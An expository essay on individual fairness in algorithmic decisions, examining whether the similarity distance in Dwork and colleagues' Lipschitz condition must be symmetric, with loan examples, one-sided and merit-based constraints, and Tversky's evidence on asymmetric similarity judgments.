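# Asymmetric similarity in individual fairness: must the distance between two people be the same in both directions?

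## Individual fairness and its symmetric distance

Individual fairness requires decisions to give similar outcomes, or similar chances of an outcome, to people who are similar for the task at hand. The main alternative in the study of algorithmic fairness is group fairness, a family of criteria that compare averages across groups such as men and women. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues gave individual fairness its present form in *Fairness Through Awareness* (2011, usually cited by its conference publication date, 2012). The paper defines similarity by a distance, which is a number assigned to every pair of people, and assumes that this distance is symmetric, meaning that it stays the same when the two people change places. Symmetry is natural for a length on a map but less obviously right for a judgment about people, since two applicants may disagree about how alike they are.

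The paper criticized statistical parity, which requires the people who receive an outcome to have the same demographic make-up as the population. A firm can meet this requirement while inviting the weaker candidates from a minority to interview, then cite their failures as grounds for hiring fewer people from that minority in future. Statistical parity allows this because it constrains only averages. A rule that compares pairs of people would catch it, provided the distance places the strong minority candidate close to the strong majority candidate whom the firm did invite.

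### A limit on the gap between two people

Suppose a bank decides on loans. For each applicant x its procedure M produces a probability distribution M(x) over the possible outcomes, here "loan" and "no loan", and a random draw from that distribution settles the case. The procedure is individually fair if, for every pair of applicants x and y,

D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y).

The d on the right measures how different the two people are for the purpose of lending, and the D on the left measures how different their chances are. This is a Lipschitz condition, which means the outputs may not be further apart than the inputs.

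The simplest choice for D is the total variation distance. For two distributions P and Q over a set of outcomes, it is half the sum, over all outcomes a, of |P(a) − Q(a)|. Suppose Ana has a 70% chance of a loan and Ben has a 55% chance. Their total variation distance is ½(|0.70 − 0.55| + |0.30 − 0.45|) = 0.15, which is the gap between their chances of a loan. The distance always equals this gap when there are only two outcomes, so M(x) can stand for x's chance of the good outcome and the condition becomes |M(x) − M(y)| ≤ d(x, y). If d(Ana, Ben) is 0.20, the bank satisfies the condition. If it is 0.10, the bank must narrow the gap by at least 0.05, and it may do so by raising Ben's chance, lowering Ana's, or both.

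The definition would be close to useless without the randomness. If a bank gave only definite yeses and noes, the gap between its answers to any two applicants would be either 0 or 1. Any two applicants at a distance below 1 would then need the same answer, and a chain of such pairs would soon force the bank to give everybody the same answer.

The condition does not determine who deserves a loan. A bank that gives every applicant a 5% chance satisfies it, as does a bank that gives every applicant a 95% chance. Dwork and colleagues therefore pair the condition with a loss function, which represents what the decision-maker wants, and look for the procedure with the smallest expected loss among those that satisfy the condition. For a known distance and a finite set of people, this is a linear program, which a computer can solve efficiently. The condition also does not determine who should have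 the higher chance. If the distance between Ana and Ben is 0.20, either one's chance may be up to 0.20 higher than the other's. Dwork and colleagues give the example of two advertisers who use the same distance, one looking for customers with good credit and the other for customers with poor credit.

They also consider a second choice for D, the logarithm of the largest factor by which the two people's chances of any outcome differ. For Ana and Ben, the largest factor is 1.5, for refusal (45% against 30%), so the distance is about 0.41. Under either choice, D(M(x), M(y)) equals D(M(y), M(x)), so the left-hand side of the condition is symmetric whatever one assumes about the right.

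### The axioms, and a footnote

A distance in the mathematician's full sense, a metric, obeys four rules:

- Non-negativity: d(x, y) ≥ 0.
- Zero self-distance: d(x, x) = 0, and no two distinct points are at distance 0.
- Symmetry: d(x, y) = d(y, x).
- The triangle inequality: d(x, z) ≤ d(x, y) + d(y, z), so that a detour through y is never shorter than the direct way.

Fairness researchers rarely want the second half of the zero rule, which says that two different people can't be at distance 0. Yeom and Fredrikson (2020) explicitly drop it in *Individual Fairness Revisited*. In their hiring example, two applicants who differ only in race should be at distance 0. A model that is fair under such a distance cannot use race directly.

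Dwork and colleagues use the word "metric" throughout, but they write in their first footnote that they strictly need only a function that is non-negative, symmetric and zero from a person to themselves. This requirement omits the triangle inequality but keeps symmetry, and they don't explain either choice in the footnote.

The definition shows why the paper could drop the triangle inequality without changing the fairness requirement. Suppose the distance is 0.10 between Ana and Ben, 0.10 between Ben and Chloe, and 0.50 between Ana and Chloe, which violates the inequality. The bank must keep Ana's chance of a loan within 0.10 of Ben's, and Ben's within 0.10 of Chloe's, so Ana's and Chloe's chances can differ by at most 0.20 and the 0.50 limit has no effect. Differences between loan chances always satisfy the triangle inequality, so a distance that violates it only contains some limits that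 are looser than necessary. A few of the paper's theorems do need a full metric, including one that bounds how far the average outcomes of two groups can differ under the condition. The footnote gives no indication of whether symmetry could also be dropped without changing the requirement.

### Who sets the distance

Symmetry is easier to accept once one sees what Dwork and colleagues take the distance to be. It "expresses ground truth" about which people are alike for the task. Where ground truth is out of reach, it expresses the best approximation on which society can agree. They want it public and open to continual revision, and they expect that a regulator will typically impose it or a civil rights organization propose it. The company making the decisions, which they call the vendor, gets no say in it. They assume no trust in the vendor and confine its wishes to the loss function. On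 this picture there is a fact, or at least an official view, about how alike Ana and Ben are, and neither Ana's opinion nor Ben's is part of it. (Some philosophers object to any such single standard.)

Later papers mostly still assume that the distance comes from outside the learning algorithm. Rothblum and Yona (2018), in *Probably Approximately Metric-Fair Learning*, suggest that an external regulator might specify it, and mention credit scores and insurance risk scores as cases where one already exists. Kim, Reingold and Rothblum (2018), in *Fairness Through Computationally-Bounded Awareness*, also propose a regulatory agency, which might see sensitive attributes that the learning algorithm cannot. They warn that a credit score may encode past discrimination.

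A credit score ranks people. The natural way to get a distance from it is to take the absolute difference between two scores, so applicants with scores of 720 and 690 are 30 points apart in both directions. Taking the absolute value removes the direction of the ranking and makes the distance symmetric, without anyone having to check whether each applicant resembles the other to the same degree.

### What later work gave up, and what it kept

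Since 2012 researchers have relaxed nearly every other part of the framework. Rothblum and Yona require the condition to hold, up to a small slack, for all but a small fraction of pairs drawn at random from the population, rather than for every pair. They relaxed it because fairness on every pair in a training sample does not carry over to people outside the sample. They also exhibit a learning task in which any efficient algorithm that must satisfy the condition for every pair does little better than a coin toss. Kim and colleagues do not assume full knowledge of the distance. Their algorithm uses noisy distances for a limited random sample of pairs and guarantees the condition on average over many overlapping sets of pairs. A footnote extends their results beyond metrics to "non-negative symmetric distance functions".

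Yeom and Fredrikson start from a finished model instead of a distance. They look for the tightest distance under which the model would count as fair, so that people can discuss whether that distance is reasonable. For a linear regression, the tightest distance in the family of weighted distances they consider is the sum of the differences between two people on each feature, weighted by the absolute value of that feature's coefficient. If the model raises a person's score for higher income and lowers it for more debt, the distance reflects how much each feature affects the score but not in which direction.

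Bechavod, Jung and Wu (2020), in *Metric-Free Individual Fairness in Online Learning*, went furthest in relaxing the requirements on the distance. A human auditor looks at decisions and points to a pair whose treatment seems unfair. Nobody writes the distance down, and it need not follow any formula and may change from one round to the next. They doubt that human judgments of similarity will form a metric, and the failure they mention is of the triangle inequality. They still require the distance to be non-negative and symmetric. Bechavod and Roth (2022), in *Individually Fair Learning with One-Sided Feedback*, and Bechavod (2024), in *Monotone Individual Fairness*, keep the same two requirements for groups of auditors. *An Algorithmic Framework for Fairness Elicitation* (Jung, Kearns and colleagues, 2019) is an exception because it lets people say that one person should do at least as well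 as another.

Current methods often build symmetry into the formula, where no data can dislodge it. Olson, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalizing Individual Fairness via Gradient Descent and Bradley-Terry Models*, learn a distance from experts' answers to questions of the form "is person i more similar to j or to k?". They describe each person by a list of numbers x and assume that the true distance is a Mahalanobis distance,

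d(x_i, x_j) = √[(x_i − x_j)ᵀ K (x_i − x_j)],

where the matrix K, which the algorithm has to estimate, says how much each feature and each combination of features counts. Swapping i and j turns x_i − x_j into its negative. The difference occurs twice in the formula, the two minus signs cancel, and the distance is unchanged. This holds for every K, so the algorithm could not return an asymmetric distance even if the experts' judgments were asymmetric.

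Their questions could in principle reveal such judgments, because each one has a reference person, i. Suppose an expert says that Ana is more like Ben than like Chloe, that Ben is more like Chloe than like Ana, and that Chloe is more like Ana than like Ben. No symmetric distance fits these answers. The first makes Ana–Ben shorter than Ana–Chloe, the second makes Ben–Chloe shorter than Ana–Ben, and the third makes Ana–Chloe shorter than Ben–Chloe, so each distance would have to be shorter than itself. An asymmetric distance can fit all three answers. Olson and colleagues use a Bradley–Terry model, a standard statistical model of comparisons, which treats this inconsistency as error. In the model, the expert sometimes picks the more distant person, with a probability that falls as the difference between the squared distances grows.

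In the paper's experiments, Olson and colleagues drew a random Mahalanobis distance for each dataset, simulated the experts' answers from it, and then recovered it well enough that a classifier trained on the estimate scored within one percent of its fairness under the true distance. This is good evidence that the algorithm works when its assumption is correct, but not evidence about how experts judge people.

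Other recent methods get symmetry more directly, by using a standard distance that is already symmetric. *B-Fair* (2026) computes a Mahalanobis distance from the spread of the data and uses it to build a graph of peers, in which the tie between two people is always mutual and weakens smoothly as their distance grows. In *On the use of graph models to achieve individual and group fairness*, Pérez-Peralta, Benítez-Peña and Lillo (2026) use ordinary Euclidean distance. They acknowledge that choosing a distance requires deep knowledge of the domain and say they chose theirs for simplicity. I suspect simplicity explains much of why symmetry has lasted so long, though no one in these papers says so.

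### Asymmetry, disagreement and personal distance

A critic of the single symmetric distance may mean any of three things, which are easy to confuse. The example of Ana and Ben, with the numbers 0.05 and 0.20, is enough to distinguish them.

A shared distance can be asymmetric. For example, a regulator could publish one function that every bank must use, with d(Ana, Ben) = 0.05 and d(Ben, Ana) = 0.20. The regulator judges Ben a close match when Ana is the reference point, but judges Ana a poorer match when Ben is. Both distances are the regulator's judgments and don't depend on Ana's or Ben's opinion.

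Judges can disagree about the distance between two people even when each judge's distance is symmetric. One judge might put the pair at 0.05 and another at 0.20, with each giving the same number in both directions. Bechavod and Roth consider this kind of disagreement, using a panel that reports a violation when a chosen share of its members object. Averaging the judges' distances, or taking the smallest or largest, still gives a symmetric distance, however much the judges disagree.

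Personal distances come from the people whom the decision affects. Ana might consider Ben very similar to herself and put him at a distance of 0.05, while Ben sees less resemblance and puts her at 0.20. *A New Notion of Individually Fair Clustering* (Chakrabarti, Dickerson and colleagues, 2021) uses a yes-or-no version of this idea, in which each person has a set of others they perceive as similar to themselves and compares their own treatment with that of the people in the set. Ana's set can include Ben even if his doesn't include her, although the underlying metric is still symmetric.

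Personal distances look like many functions, one for each person, but they fit together into one. Write d(x, y) for x's view of y. Each person then fills in one row of a table:

| Whose view | of Ana | of Ben | of Chloe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana's | 0 | 0.05 | 0.30 |
| Ben's | 0.20 | 0 | 0.10 |
| Chloe's | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0 |

The table is a function on ordered pairs, and it is symmetric only if the two people in every pair agree on the distance between them. Only Ana and Chloe do. A symmetric distance among three people is specified by three numbers, but this one requires six. Mathematically, it is the same kind of object as the regulator's asymmetric distance, so any result about one applies to the other.

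The two cases differ in where the numbers come from, which affects what one may assume about them. A regulator can apply one scale throughout, whereas Ana's 0.30 and Chloe's 0.30 may not mean the same thing. A regulator can also make the distance a quasi-metric, which obeys the triangle inequality but need not be symmetric. The triangle inequality fails in the table because Ana puts Chloe at 0.30, while the distances from Ana to Ben and from Ben to Chloe add up to only 0.05 + 0.10 = 0.15. That sum combines Ana's opinion of Ben with Ben's opinion of Chloe, and there is no reason why Ana's own figure for Chloe should stay within it.

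The table can be asymmetric even if each person's own distance is symmetric. Ana may believe that she and Ben are 0.05 apart in both directions, while Ben believes they are 0.20 apart in both directions. Ana's number goes in her row and Ben's goes in his, so their disagreement makes the table asymmetric.

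## What an asymmetric distance changes in the fairness constraint

Dropping symmetry from the original definition makes no difference to which decisions count as fair. Dwork and colleagues impose their condition for every x and every y, so it applies to each pair twice, once in each order. If a regulator sets d(Ana, Ben) = 0.05 and d(Ben, Ana) = 0.20, the bank has two requirements to meet:

|M(Ana) − M(Ben)| ≤ 0.05 and |M(Ben) − M(Ana)| ≤ 0.20.

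The left-hand sides are the same number, so any procedure that meets the first requirement also meets the second. The bank would face the same rule if the regulator had published 0.05 for both directions. In general, a procedure satisfies the two-sided constraint for a distance d exactly when it satisfies it for

d_min(x, y) = min{d(x, y), d(y, x)},

which is symmetric. The argument assumes only that the gap between two people's outcomes is the same in both directions, so it holds for any number of outcomes and for the logarithmic measure of difference too. Fairness papers don't appear to state this result, probably because they assume symmetry from the start. It means that Dwork and colleagues could have left symmetry out of their footnote without changing the requirement.

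If each person judges the distance for themselves, the smaller of the two distances sets the limit under the two-sided constraint. Suppose Ana's chance of a loan is 0.10 higher than Ben's. Ben considers a gap of up to 0.20 reasonable, but Ana thinks the two of them are almost alike. The constraint therefore rules out the gap, even though Ben, the person it disadvantages, accepts it. *Individual Fairness in Hindsight* (Gupta and Kamble, 2018) describes a similar case, in which a bank approves a much larger loan for B than for a similar applicant, A. A would call this unfair and B might not, but under the classical definition it is unfair if either of them could object.

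### A limit on how far one person may be ahead

For the larger distance to have any effect, the constraint has to compare outcomes with a direction as well. The one-sided constraint does this. It requires, for every ordered pair of people,

M(y) − M(x) ≤ d(x, y),

where M is the chance of the good outcome. So y may be ahead of x by at most d(x, y). If y is behind x, the left-hand side is negative and the inequality holds automatically. With personal distances, d(x, y) is x's judgment of y, so the person who is behind determines how large a lead is acceptable. (Preference-informed individual fairness, a published definition that takes account of what people want, reduces to this constraint when there are two outcomes and everybody wants the same one.)

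Suppose two applicants have d(A, B) = 0.1 and d(B, A) = 0.4. B's chance of a loan may exceed A's by at most 0.1, and A's may exceed B's by at most 0.4. If B's chance is 0.5, A's can range from 0.4 to 0.9. The two-sided constraint would limit A's chance to between 0.4 and 0.6.

If the distance is symmetric, the one-sided constraint is equivalent to the two-sided one, because applying M(y) − M(x) ≤ d(x, y) to both orders of a pair limits the difference to the same number in each direction. Venegas Martínez, Durand-Cartagena and Jaramillo (2024) note the general form of this equivalence in *Pointwise semi-Lipschitz functions and Banach-Stone theorems*, and Dwork and colleagues use it in a proof when they replace an absolute value with two one-sided inequalities. The constraint therefore differs from the original definition only if the distance is asymmetric and the comparison is one-sided.

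The one-sided inequality also requires agreement about which outcome is good. If a regulator applied it to refusals as well as loans, d(x, y) would limit the gap in both directions, because a higher chance of refusal means a lower chance of a loan. The smaller of the two distances would then set the limit again. When an advertiser chooses which of several credit cards to show, people may not all rank the cards in the same way. Gupta and Kamble restrict their theory to decisions that everyone affected would rank in the same way, such as larger loans, shorter jail terms and lower prices.

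Fairness in hindsight is a published example of a one-sided constraint. A bank decides on applicants one at a time, and each must receive at least as much as every earlier applicant did, minus an allowance proportional to the distance between the two. There is no limit on how much more a later applicant may receive. The underlying distance is an ordinary metric, so the asymmetry comes entirely from the order of arrival. The rule can still be written with an asymmetric distance that is finite from a later applicant to an earlier one and infinite in the other direction.

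Gupta and Kamble show that the direction matters a lot when the bank has to learn who repays. Under a two-sided rule over time, the bank must give every applicant of the same type the same amount forever, so it repeats its early mistakes. Its total shortfall against the best fair policy grows in proportion to the number of applicants, except in trivial cases. Under fairness in hindsight, the bank can start by lending everyone the same small amount and raise the amounts for some types once it has learned enough. The shortfall then grows more slowly than the number of applicants, and in favourable cases only logarithmically. The method works badly if small loans give little information about who would repay large ones. If the bank already knows who repays, neither rule does better in the long run than choosing the best fair procedure once and keeping it.

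### Limits add up along a chain

Now add a third applicant, C, with d(B, C) = 0.2 and d(A, C) = 0.9. As under the two-sided constraint, a direct limit has no effect if a chain of other limits is tighter. B may be ahead of A by at most 0.1, and C may be ahead of B by at most 0.2, so

M(C) − M(A) = [M(C) − M(B)] + [M(B) − M(A)] ≤ 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3.

C's chance can therefore exceed A's by at most 0.3, not 0.9. Chances of 0.5 for A, 0.6 for B and 0.8 for C reach this limit.

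The same addition works along a chain of any length. Let d*(x, y) be the smallest total over all chains from x to y, including the direct step. A procedure satisfies the one-sided constraint for d exactly when it satisfies it for d*. d* obeys the triangle inequality, because joining a chain from x to y with a chain from y to z gives a chain from x to z. It need not be symmetric, because the chains from y back to x use different distances. So d* is a quasi-metric, and a regulator who uses the one-sided constraint can assume a quasi-metric without changing which procedures are allowed.

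Computer scientists who analyse programs use this construction to track limits on the differences between variables. *The Octagon Abstract Domain* derives the implied limits by adding along paths, as above. *A New Numerical Abstract Domain Based on Difference-Bound Matrices* proves that the shortest-path limits are the smallest ones that allow the same solutions, and that each is attained by some solution. The standard Floyd–Warshall algorithm finds them in time proportional to the cube of the number of variables. In the fairness setting, a chance can't exceed 1, so a limit above 1 is never reached. Every other limit d*(x, y) is reached if each person z has a chance equal to the smaller of d*(x, z) and 1.

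A regulator has a practical reason to publish a quasi-metric from the outset. Suppose the bank decides on A and C before B applies. The direct limit allows C to be ahead of A by up to 0.9, so the bank gives A a chance of 0.05 and C a chance of 0.90. B's chance can then be at most 0.15, because B may be ahead of A by only 0.1, but it must be at least 0.70, because C may be ahead of B by only 0.2. No chance meets both conditions, so the bank must either treat somebody unfairly or reopen an old decision.

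This cannot happen if the distance obeys the triangle inequality. Mathematicians call a function that satisfies a one-sided constraint semi-Lipschitz. *Functional analysis in asymmetric normed spaces* (2010) presents Mustăța's theorem that such a function on part of a quasi-metric space always extends to the whole space under the same limits. If the bank had respected the limit of 0.3 and given A 0.5 and C 0.7, it could have given B anything from 0.5 to 0.6.

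A less welcome effect of chains is that they can override personal distances. In the table of Ana, Ben and Chloe's views, Ana would accept a lead of 0.30 for Chloe, but the chain through Ben limits it to 0.15 because of his opinion of Chloe, even though he is not part of the comparison. In a large population with many short distances, such chains could make most people's larger distances irrelevant.

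### Ratios instead of differences

A difference of 0.05 is small if two people's chances are around 0.5 and large if they are around 0.1. The logarithmic measure of difference avoids this problem by comparing ratios. Dwork and colleagues show that it amounts to requiring, for every ordered pair and every outcome a,

M(x)(a) ≤ e^d(x, y) · M(y)(a),

where M(x)(a) is x's chance of outcome a. The inequality limits how far x may be ahead of y, whereas the one-sided constraint above uses d(x, y) to limit how far y may be ahead of x. If d is asymmetric and the regulator imposes just this inequality for each ordered pair, the two distances set different limits.

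Let d(x, y) = ln 1.2 and d(y, x) = ln 2, and suppose y has a 10% chance of a loan. Then x's chance can be at most 1.2 times y's, and y's can be at most twice x's, so x's chance must be between 5% and 12%. If we replaced both distances with their minimum, ln 1.2, x's chance would have to be between 8.3% and 12%. The inequalities for refusal don't narrow either range, because both people are likely to be refused and the ratio between their chances of refusal is close to 1.

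Limits on the chance of refusal matter when the good outcome is common. If y's chance of a loan is 0.5, so is y's chance of refusal. The distance d(x, y) limits x's chance of refusal to 0.6, so x's chance of a loan must be at least 0.4. The other distance, d(y, x), would have allowed a chance as low as 0.25. The permitted range is 0.40 to 0.60, only slightly wider than the 0.417 to 0.583 under the symmetric minimum. So if the inequality covers every outcome, asymmetry has most of its effect when the good outcome is rare, as with a scholarship or a scarce job. A regulator who wanted the full effect could apply the inequality to loans alone, and x's range would then be 0.25 to 0.60.

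The multiplicative form comes from differential privacy, a standard for publishing statistics about a database without revealing much about any one person in it. An algorithm is differentially private if changing one record multiplies the probability of any output by at most e^ε, where a smaller ε means more privacy. Dwork and colleagues point out that this is a case of their fairness condition, with databases in place of people and a distance equal to ε times the number of records in which two databases differ. That distance is symmetric because the number of differing records is the same whichever database you start from.

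Privacy researchers have already dropped the symmetry. *One-sided Differential Privacy* (Doudalis, Kotsoginannis and colleagues, 2017) lets a policy mark some records as sensitive. A database D′ is a neighbour of D if replacing one sensitive record in D with any other record produces D′, and the inequality has to hold only from D to D′. A database with no sensitive records has no neighbours, but it is a neighbour of every database that differs from it only in one sensitive record.

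In an example from Doudalis and colleagues, a building tracks its occupants and treats only the smokers' lounge as sensitive. If the system reported every location except the lounge, Bob's absence from the report would reveal where he was. Under one-sided privacy, the system may report a non-sensitive location truthfully, as long as it stays silent often enough for silence to be uninformative. The ratio condition requires silence in at least a fraction e^−ε of the non-sensitive cases, or about 37% for ε = 1. Ordinary differential privacy would prohibit the truthful report, because its probability is positive when Bob is elsewhere and zero when he is in the lounge. They report up to 25 times better accuracy than the best ordinary methods on some data. *Asymmetric Differential Privacy* (2021) uses a different asymmetric neighbour relation, so that an answer can err in only one direction.

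### Merit as an asymmetric distance

One asymmetric distance is already implicit in many decisions. Let q(x) be a person's qualification for the task, such as the probability of repaying a loan, and define

d(x, y) = max(0, q(y) − q(x)).

The distance from x to y is how much better qualified y is than x, or zero if y is no better qualified. Venegas Martínez and colleagues treat this formula as the natural asymmetric distance on the number line. Under the one-sided constraint, a less qualified person may never be ahead of a more qualified one, whose lead may be at most the difference in their qualifications.

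Suppose Ana's qualification is 0.8 and Ben's is 0.6. Under the merit distance, Ana's chance may exceed Ben's by 0 to 0.2. The absolute difference |q(x) − q(y)|, the usual way to turn a credit score into a distance, lets either of them be ahead by up to 0.2, so a bank could give Ben a 70% chance and Ana a 50% chance and still count as individually fair.

No symmetric distance can reproduce the merit rule, because one that lets Ana be ahead of Ben by 0.2 must also let Ben be ahead of Ana by 0.2. Venegas Martínez and colleagues mention that a quasi-metric is commonly made symmetric by taking the larger of the two distances or their average. For merit, the larger is |q(x) − q(y)| and the average is half of that, so both allow the less qualified person to be ahead. The two-sided constraint uses the smaller distance, which is zero for every pair because at least one person in each pair is no better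 qualified than the other. A regulator who combined the merit distance with the two-sided constraint would therefore force the bank to give everybody the same chance. This is the clearest case I know of where symmetry rules out a fairness rule that people would consider reasonable.

*Fairness in Learning* (Joseph, Kearns and colleagues, 2016) defines fairness by merit for an algorithm that has to learn who is qualified. In each round, one applicant arrives from each of k groups, and the algorithm chooses one of them and observes the result, for example whether the applicant repays. The algorithm is fair if, with high probability, it never gives one applicant a higher chance of being chosen than another unless the first has a higher expected payoff. In the notation used here, d(x, y) is 0 if y is no better than x, and 1 otherwise. This distance is also a quasi-metric, but it doesn't limit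 how much higher the better applicant's chance can be. If two applicants have repayment probabilities of 0.80 and 0.79, this rule lets the bank choose the first every time. The merit distance limits the difference between their chances to 0.01, which keeps the idea that similar people should receive similar treatment.

The limit also makes the merit distance less sensitive to measurement error. If each person's q is wrong by at most 0.02, then max(0, q(y) − q(x)) is wrong by at most 0.04. Under Joseph and colleagues' definition, the same error can reverse the order of two nearly equal applicants and change the permitted lead from zero to unlimited.

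Joseph and colleagues describe their definition as closely related to that of Dwork and colleagues, with expected payoff as the metric. They also consider a weaker version that requires equal treatment only for equally qualified people, which is a special case of Dwork and colleagues' framework. They prefer the stronger definition because it rules out favouring the worse applicant.

The main finding of Joseph and colleagues is that learning fairly is slow. In the simplest setting, where each group has a fixed average payoff, an ordinary algorithm starts to perform well after a number of rounds proportional to k. A fair one needs a number proportional to k³, and no fair algorithm can do better. The delay arises because the algorithm must avoid unequal treatment before there is enough data to show who is better. The direction of the comparison does not cause it, since they prove the same lower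 bound for the weaker version, which has no direction. In a follow-up, *Fair Algorithms for Infinite and Contextual Bandits* (2016), the algorithms never favour x over y until the data establish that x has the higher payoff.

The merit distance is also difficult to choose, because it needs both an agreed scale and a good estimate of q. In *The Frontiers of Fairness in Machine Learning*, Chouldechova and Roth (2018) object that the original definition needs an agreed similarity metric, and that the merit-based one needs strong assumptions about how people's recorded features relate to their true quality. If q comes from a credit score that encodes past discrimination, the one-sided constraint may be worse than a symmetric one, because it prohibits a bank from placing an underrated applicant ahead of an overrated one.

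### Optimization and group averages

An asymmetric distance does not make the decision-maker's problem harder to solve. The one-sided constraint is a linear inequality for each ordered pair of people. Dwork and colleagues' linear program already contains these inequalities, because each absolute value becomes two of them, so only the numbers on the right-hand sides change. The program always has a solution, since giving everyone the same chance makes every left-hand side zero and no distance is negative. The same is true of the multiplicative form.

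Every procedure that satisfies the two-sided constraint for a given d also satisfies the one-sided constraint, so the decision-maker can do at least as well under the one-sided constraint. Suppose the bank expects to earn 100 dollars by lending to A and to lose 100 by lending to B, with d(A, B) = 0.1 and d(B, A) = 0.4 as before. Its expected profit is 100 dollars times A's lead over B in the probability of getting a loan. The two-sided constraint limits that profit to 10 dollars, and the one-sided constraint limits it to 40. If the expected profit and loss were swapped between A and B, the bank could earn at most 10 dollars under either constraint.

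An asymmetric distance also affects what individual fairness guarantees to groups. For a metric with no distance above 1, Dwork and colleagues prove that the largest possible gap between the average chances of two groups, S and T, under an individually fair procedure equals the earthmover distance between the groups. This is the smallest average distance that units must move to turn one group into the other, where the distance from x to y is d(x, y). Individual fairness therefore keeps the groups' averages close if their members are similar.

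The one-sided constraint sets two such limits, one in each direction. If we pair each member x of S with a member y of T, y may be ahead of x by at most d(x, y), so T's average may exceed S's by at most the average of these distances. The pairing with the smallest average distance gives the tightest limit, and that average is the earthmover distance from S to T. The limit on how far S's average may exceed T's depends instead on the distances from members of T to members of S.

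The limits are also exact. Ozawa, Sakurai and Yamada (2020), in *Heat flow and concentration of measure on directed graphs*, point out that the duality theorem linking transport costs to the largest difference in averages does not need a symmetric cost. They define the permitted functions by f(y) − f(x) ≤ d(x, y), which is the one-sided constraint. *Ricci Flow on Weighted Digraphs with Balancing Factor* (2025) notes that when the cost is asymmetric, moving one distribution to another generally has a different cost from moving it back. Both papers are about the geometry of networks, and fairness researchers don't appear to have applied the duality result to fairness. It carries over directly if d is a quasi-metric with no distance above 1, so that the chances fit between 0 and 1.

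A small example with the merit distance shows the difference. Group S has two members with qualifications of 0.4 and 0.9, and group T has two with 0.6 and 0.8. From S to T, the pairing with the smallest average distance matches 0.4 with 0.6, at a distance of 0.2, and 0.9 with 0.8, at a distance of 0, for an average of 0.10. From T to S, the same pairing gives distances of 0 and 0.1, for an average of 0.05. So T may be ahead by at most 0.10 on average, and S by at most 0.05.

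Under the absolute difference, either group may be ahead by 0.15. The bank can put T ahead by 0.15 by giving the members of S chances of 0 and 0.2, and the members of T chances of 0.2 and 0.3. The person with a qualification of 0.8 then has a better chance than the person with 0.9, which the merit distance prohibits.

With personal distances, the limit on T's lead depends on how the members of S see the members of T. If the members of a minority regard themselves as close to their majority counterparts, the majority's average lead must be small, whatever the majority's members think. If the distances violate the triangle inequality, shortest-path distances replace them, and other people's judgments can tighten the limit further.

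## Evidence on whether people judge similarity symmetrically

A regulator defines the merit distance to be asymmetric, but whether people's own judgments of similarity are asymmetric is an empirical question. The modern debate about it goes back to Tversky's *Features of Similarity* (1977). At the time, most psychologists used geometric models, which represent objects as points in a space and treat the distance between two points as the dissimilarity of the objects. Tversky argued that judgments of similarity don't behave like distances. To challenge the triangle inequality, he pointed out that Jamaica is similar to Cuba because they are geographically close, and Cuba is similar to Russia because of their politics, but Jamaica and Russia are not similar at all.

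Tversky's objection to symmetry begins with how people state comparisons. In the statement "a is like b", the speaker compares a subject, a, with a referent, b. People say that a son resembles his father or that an ellipse is like a circle, and seldom say the reverse. They tend to choose the more salient object as the referent, where salience covers familiarity, prominence and richness of detail. He predicted that the same preference would affect ratings, so people would judge an ellipse to be more similar to a circle than a circle is to an ellipse.

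### The contrast model

Tversky represents each object as a set of features. If a has the features A and b has the features B, the similarity of a to b is

s(a, b) = θ f(A ∩ B) − α f(A − B) − β f(B − A).

The first term covers the features that a and b share, the second those that only a has, and the third those that only b has. The function f measures the salience of a set of features, and θ, α and β are weights. If α = β, similarity is symmetric. Tversky's "focusing hypothesis" is that people attend more to the subject of a comparison than to the referent, which makes α larger than β.

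Suppose a loan officer compares the files of Ana and Ben, and f simply counts features. Both have a salaried job, a rented flat, a savings account and no missed payments. Ana's file also shows a student loan. Ben's is longer and also shows a car loan, a credit card, a phone contract, a store account and a second job. With θ = 1, α = 0.5 and β = 0.1,

s(Ana, Ben) = 4 − 0.5 × 1 − 0.1 × 5 = 3.0,

s(Ben, Ana) = 4 − 0.5 × 5 − 0.1 × 1 = 1.4.

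The officer finds Ana more like Ben than Ben is like Ana, because Ben's five extra features count heavily only when he is the subject. If the salience of a set is the sum of the salience of its features, the difference between the two directions is always

s(a, b) − s(b, a) = (α − β)[f(B) − f(A)].

Tversky also gives a ratio model, which keeps similarity between 0 and 1:

s(a, b) = f(A ∩ B) / [f(A ∩ B) + α f(A − B) + β f(B − A)].

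With the same numbers, Ana's similarity to Ben is 4/5 = 0.80 and Ben's to Ana is 4/6.6, or about 0.61. Subtracting each from 1 gives a distance. The names switch order because x is the referent in d(x, y), so d(Ben, Ana) = 0.20 and d(Ana, Ben) = 0.39. Under the one-sided constraint, Ben's chance of a loan could then exceed Ana's by up to 0.39, while hers could exceed his by only 0.20. Ben is allowed the larger lead because his file is longer, and this would be true even if his five extra entries were all bad debts.

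### The country experiments

To test the prediction, Tversky and his colleague Itamar Gati gave Israeli college students 21 pairs of countries in which they considered one country more prominent, such as the USA and Mexico. One group of 69 students chose the more prominent country in each pair, and a large majority agreed with the researchers on all pairs but one. Another 69 chose between two sentences that differed only in which country was the subject. For all 21 pairs, most preferred the sentence with the less prominent country as the subject. For example, 66 preferred "North Korea is similar to Red China" and 3 preferred the reverse.

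Two further groups of 77 students each rated the similarity of the same pairs on a 20-point scale, but the groups saw the countries in each pair in opposite orders. Average similarity was higher when the prominent country was the referent, in tests across both pairs (t(20) = 2.92, p < .01) and students (t(153) = 2.99, p < .01). Two groups of 23 students rated difference instead, and they judged the prominent country to differ more from the other than the other differed from it (t(20) = 2.72, p < .01).

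These results are statistically solid, but the effect on ratings is much weaker than the effect on the choice of sentence. The t-value across students implies an average asymmetry of about a quarter of a standard deviation. If the students' scores followed a bell curve, about 40% of them would have shown the opposite asymmetry.

Tversky also reports asymmetries in tasks that don't ask for ratings. In one experiment, 32 people judged whether two block letters flashed on a noisy screen were the same. One letter was a known standard. People wrongly answered "same" 17.1% of the time when the standard contained the other letter, as E contains F, and 12.4% of the time when the other letter contained the standard. In an experiment by the psychologist Eleanor Rosch, people placed one item on a board to show how far it felt from another. They placed an off-red closer to a pure red than they placed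 a pure red to an off-red.

### Failures to replicate

The rating effect was hard to reproduce. Aguilar and Medin (1999), in *Asymmetries of comparison*, tried to extend it but did not find it in their first two experiments. In the first, 84 American students rated pairs of animals and pairs of countries on a 9-point scale. When the list contained only animals and countries, the country pairs averaged 5.48 with the prominent country as the referent and 5.39 with it as the subject, and the animal pairs averaged 4.88 in both directions. Five of the country pairs came from Tversky's list. Specifying how the items should be compared, such as by size, made no difference.

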